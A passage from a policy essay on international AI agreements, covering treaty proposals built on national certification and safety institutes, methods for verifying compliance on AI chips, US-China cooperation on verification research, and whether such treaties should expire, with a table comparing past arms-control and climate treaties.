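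Partial withdrawal would let a government act on one doubt without ending the agreement, as EASA did with the 737 MAX. The AI Office could similarly accept American data on cyberattacks but not on biological weapons, or keep using American data while drawing its own conclusions. But officials may then put up with a failing partner for longer, because each doubt seems manageable on its own.

The power to withdraw also has little effect if nobody wants to use it. The Commission has not suspended any part of its decision on the United States, and EASA acted on the 737 MAX only after two crashes.

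### What the treaty proposals assume

Proposals for AI treaties tend to assume domestic institutions that do not exist yet, or that a new government can remove.

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. It would check whether a country had written international safety standards into its law and could reliably enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell AI chips to those countries. Aviation already works somewhat like this. A UN agency audits how well governments oversee air safety, and the FAA can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that oversight falls short.

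Certification resembles an adequacy decision, since outsiders judge a country's laws and agencies. But one organisation would judge every member by the same standard, which would answer the complaint that Europe holds America to rules it does not apply to itself. Like an adequacy decision, a certificate could go out of date when a court or president changed an agency, so the organisation would then need to audit again.

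The plan assumes that the leading AI countries have begun to regulate the technology at home. In 2023 its designers thought licensing and liability rules were likely in the coming years. The EU now has binding rules, but federal testing in the United States is still voluntary for companies. If the organisation started work today, the United States would probably fail certification. Other members would then have to give up most of the leading models or ignore their own trade ban. Trager and colleagues recognise a similar danger, that a few large markets could leave and set off a cascade that weakens or ends the agreement.

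*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes the same sequence. Countries would regulate first, an international agency would then harmonise and monitor their rules, and only countries certified by the agency could import advanced chips. The paper dates from September 2024 and treats President Biden's executive order on AI as one of the foundations already in place, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. According to the paper, the full system would probably take years or decades.

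Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty that relies most on AI safety institutes. It would apply to models trained with more than a threshold amount of computation. The institutes would set and revise the threshold and test models during development. If they found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make the developer pause.

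This assumes that an institute can inspect a model's inner workings and that its government has the legal power to stop a company. CAISI cannot require a company to allow an inspection or to stop. The treaty would probably also need governments to recognize each other's test results, because an institute may get the deepest access only to models from its own country. Governments would then depend most on foreign results when they were least able to repeat the tests.

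### Can verification replace trust?

Some researchers hope to rely less on other countries' institutions by checking compliance directly. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check how a country uses large numbers of AI chips:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for instance, how much power a data centre uses
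- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work.

With little preparation, governments could start using whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence to verify compliance. A determined government could probably get around chip features, devices and sensors until research and infrastructure improve substantially. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a government that made verification a priority could have minimal versions in months and sturdier ones in a few years.

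These methods would give AI negotiators a way to verify some commitments, which the data frameworks never had, since Europeans cannot check what the NSA collects. The methods could show which model a company trained and whether it ran the agreed tests, but not whether those tests measured the right danger or whether an official felt free to report a bad result.

The United States and China might begin by developing such methods together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judged four areas by whether joint work could speed up dangerous AI, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or allow sabotage. They found verification research and shared protocols less risky than shared infrastructure and evaluations. Evaluators try to draw out a model's full ability, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve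 its own models. Tests of hacking skill may also reveal a country's weak points.

Joint testing, which allied institutes already do, is among the harder things for rivals to do together. Joint research on verification tools requires less trust, because each side can inspect the designs and repeat the experiments. One side might still hide a flaw that would let it cheat later, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find faults.

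### Should an AI agreement be meant to last?

Finke argues for an agreement that its members expect to revise. It would cap the computing power used to train a model, and it would expire after five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest large AI data centre took about that long to build, so members would have time to respond if an outsider caught up.

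The case for this design is that governments may change their minds about AI faster than about other subjects, and will hesitate to sign what they can't leave. Nobody can yet define when it would be safe to lift the limits, so it makes sense to impose them first and settle the conditions later. Earlier treaties offer little help with those conditions. Finke reviewed agreements on weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, and none specified what would have to happen for the whole treaty to end. They deal mainly with how a country leaves:

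| Agreement | Term | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan gave notice, which ended it for everyone |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | United States left in 2002 |
| New START, on nuclear weapons, 2010 | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months | Russia suspended participation in 2023; expired in 2026 |
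| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | One year | United States left twice; almost all other countries stayed |

The United States left the missile treaty and the Paris Agreement even though neither had an end date, and nothing replaced New START when its fixed term ran out.

Scher and colleagues take the other side. Their draft has no end date and requires twelve months' notice to leave. They think that superintelligence could cause human extinction and that making it safe might take decades, so a treaty that lapsed by default after a few years would be a serious risk. Members could still change the limits on training, and a technical body could redefine which research the treaty bans.

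Although their terms differ, both designs assume that the technical limits will change. Five years is short for a treaty but spans many generations of AI models, so even a five-year agreement would need revising while in force. The right limits are also unsettled. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating training runs at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold range. One proposal includes a yearly review of the threshold, and other researchers want a review every couple of months.

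Finke's plan and the other draft differ in what happens if governments stop agreeing. Under Finke's plan the limits could lapse after five to seven years, while under the other draft they would stay until a government left. Governments will prefer limits that lapse if they fear falling behind, and limits that stay if they fear losing control of AI.

The case for a long term is stronger for testing agreements, which are less drastic than limits on training. Regulators could revive the dormant EU-US medicines annex because it had never expired. The duties to give access, share alarming results and warn of changes could therefore run indefinitely, while the institutes updated the tests every few months.

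The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a similar division. Its members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, without each country ratifying the change. This is faster, but it lets officials change a country's obligations without a new vote in its parliament. Lawmakers may accept that for a list of chemicals or test questions, but they are much less likely to accept it for a rule that could stop a company from releasing a model.
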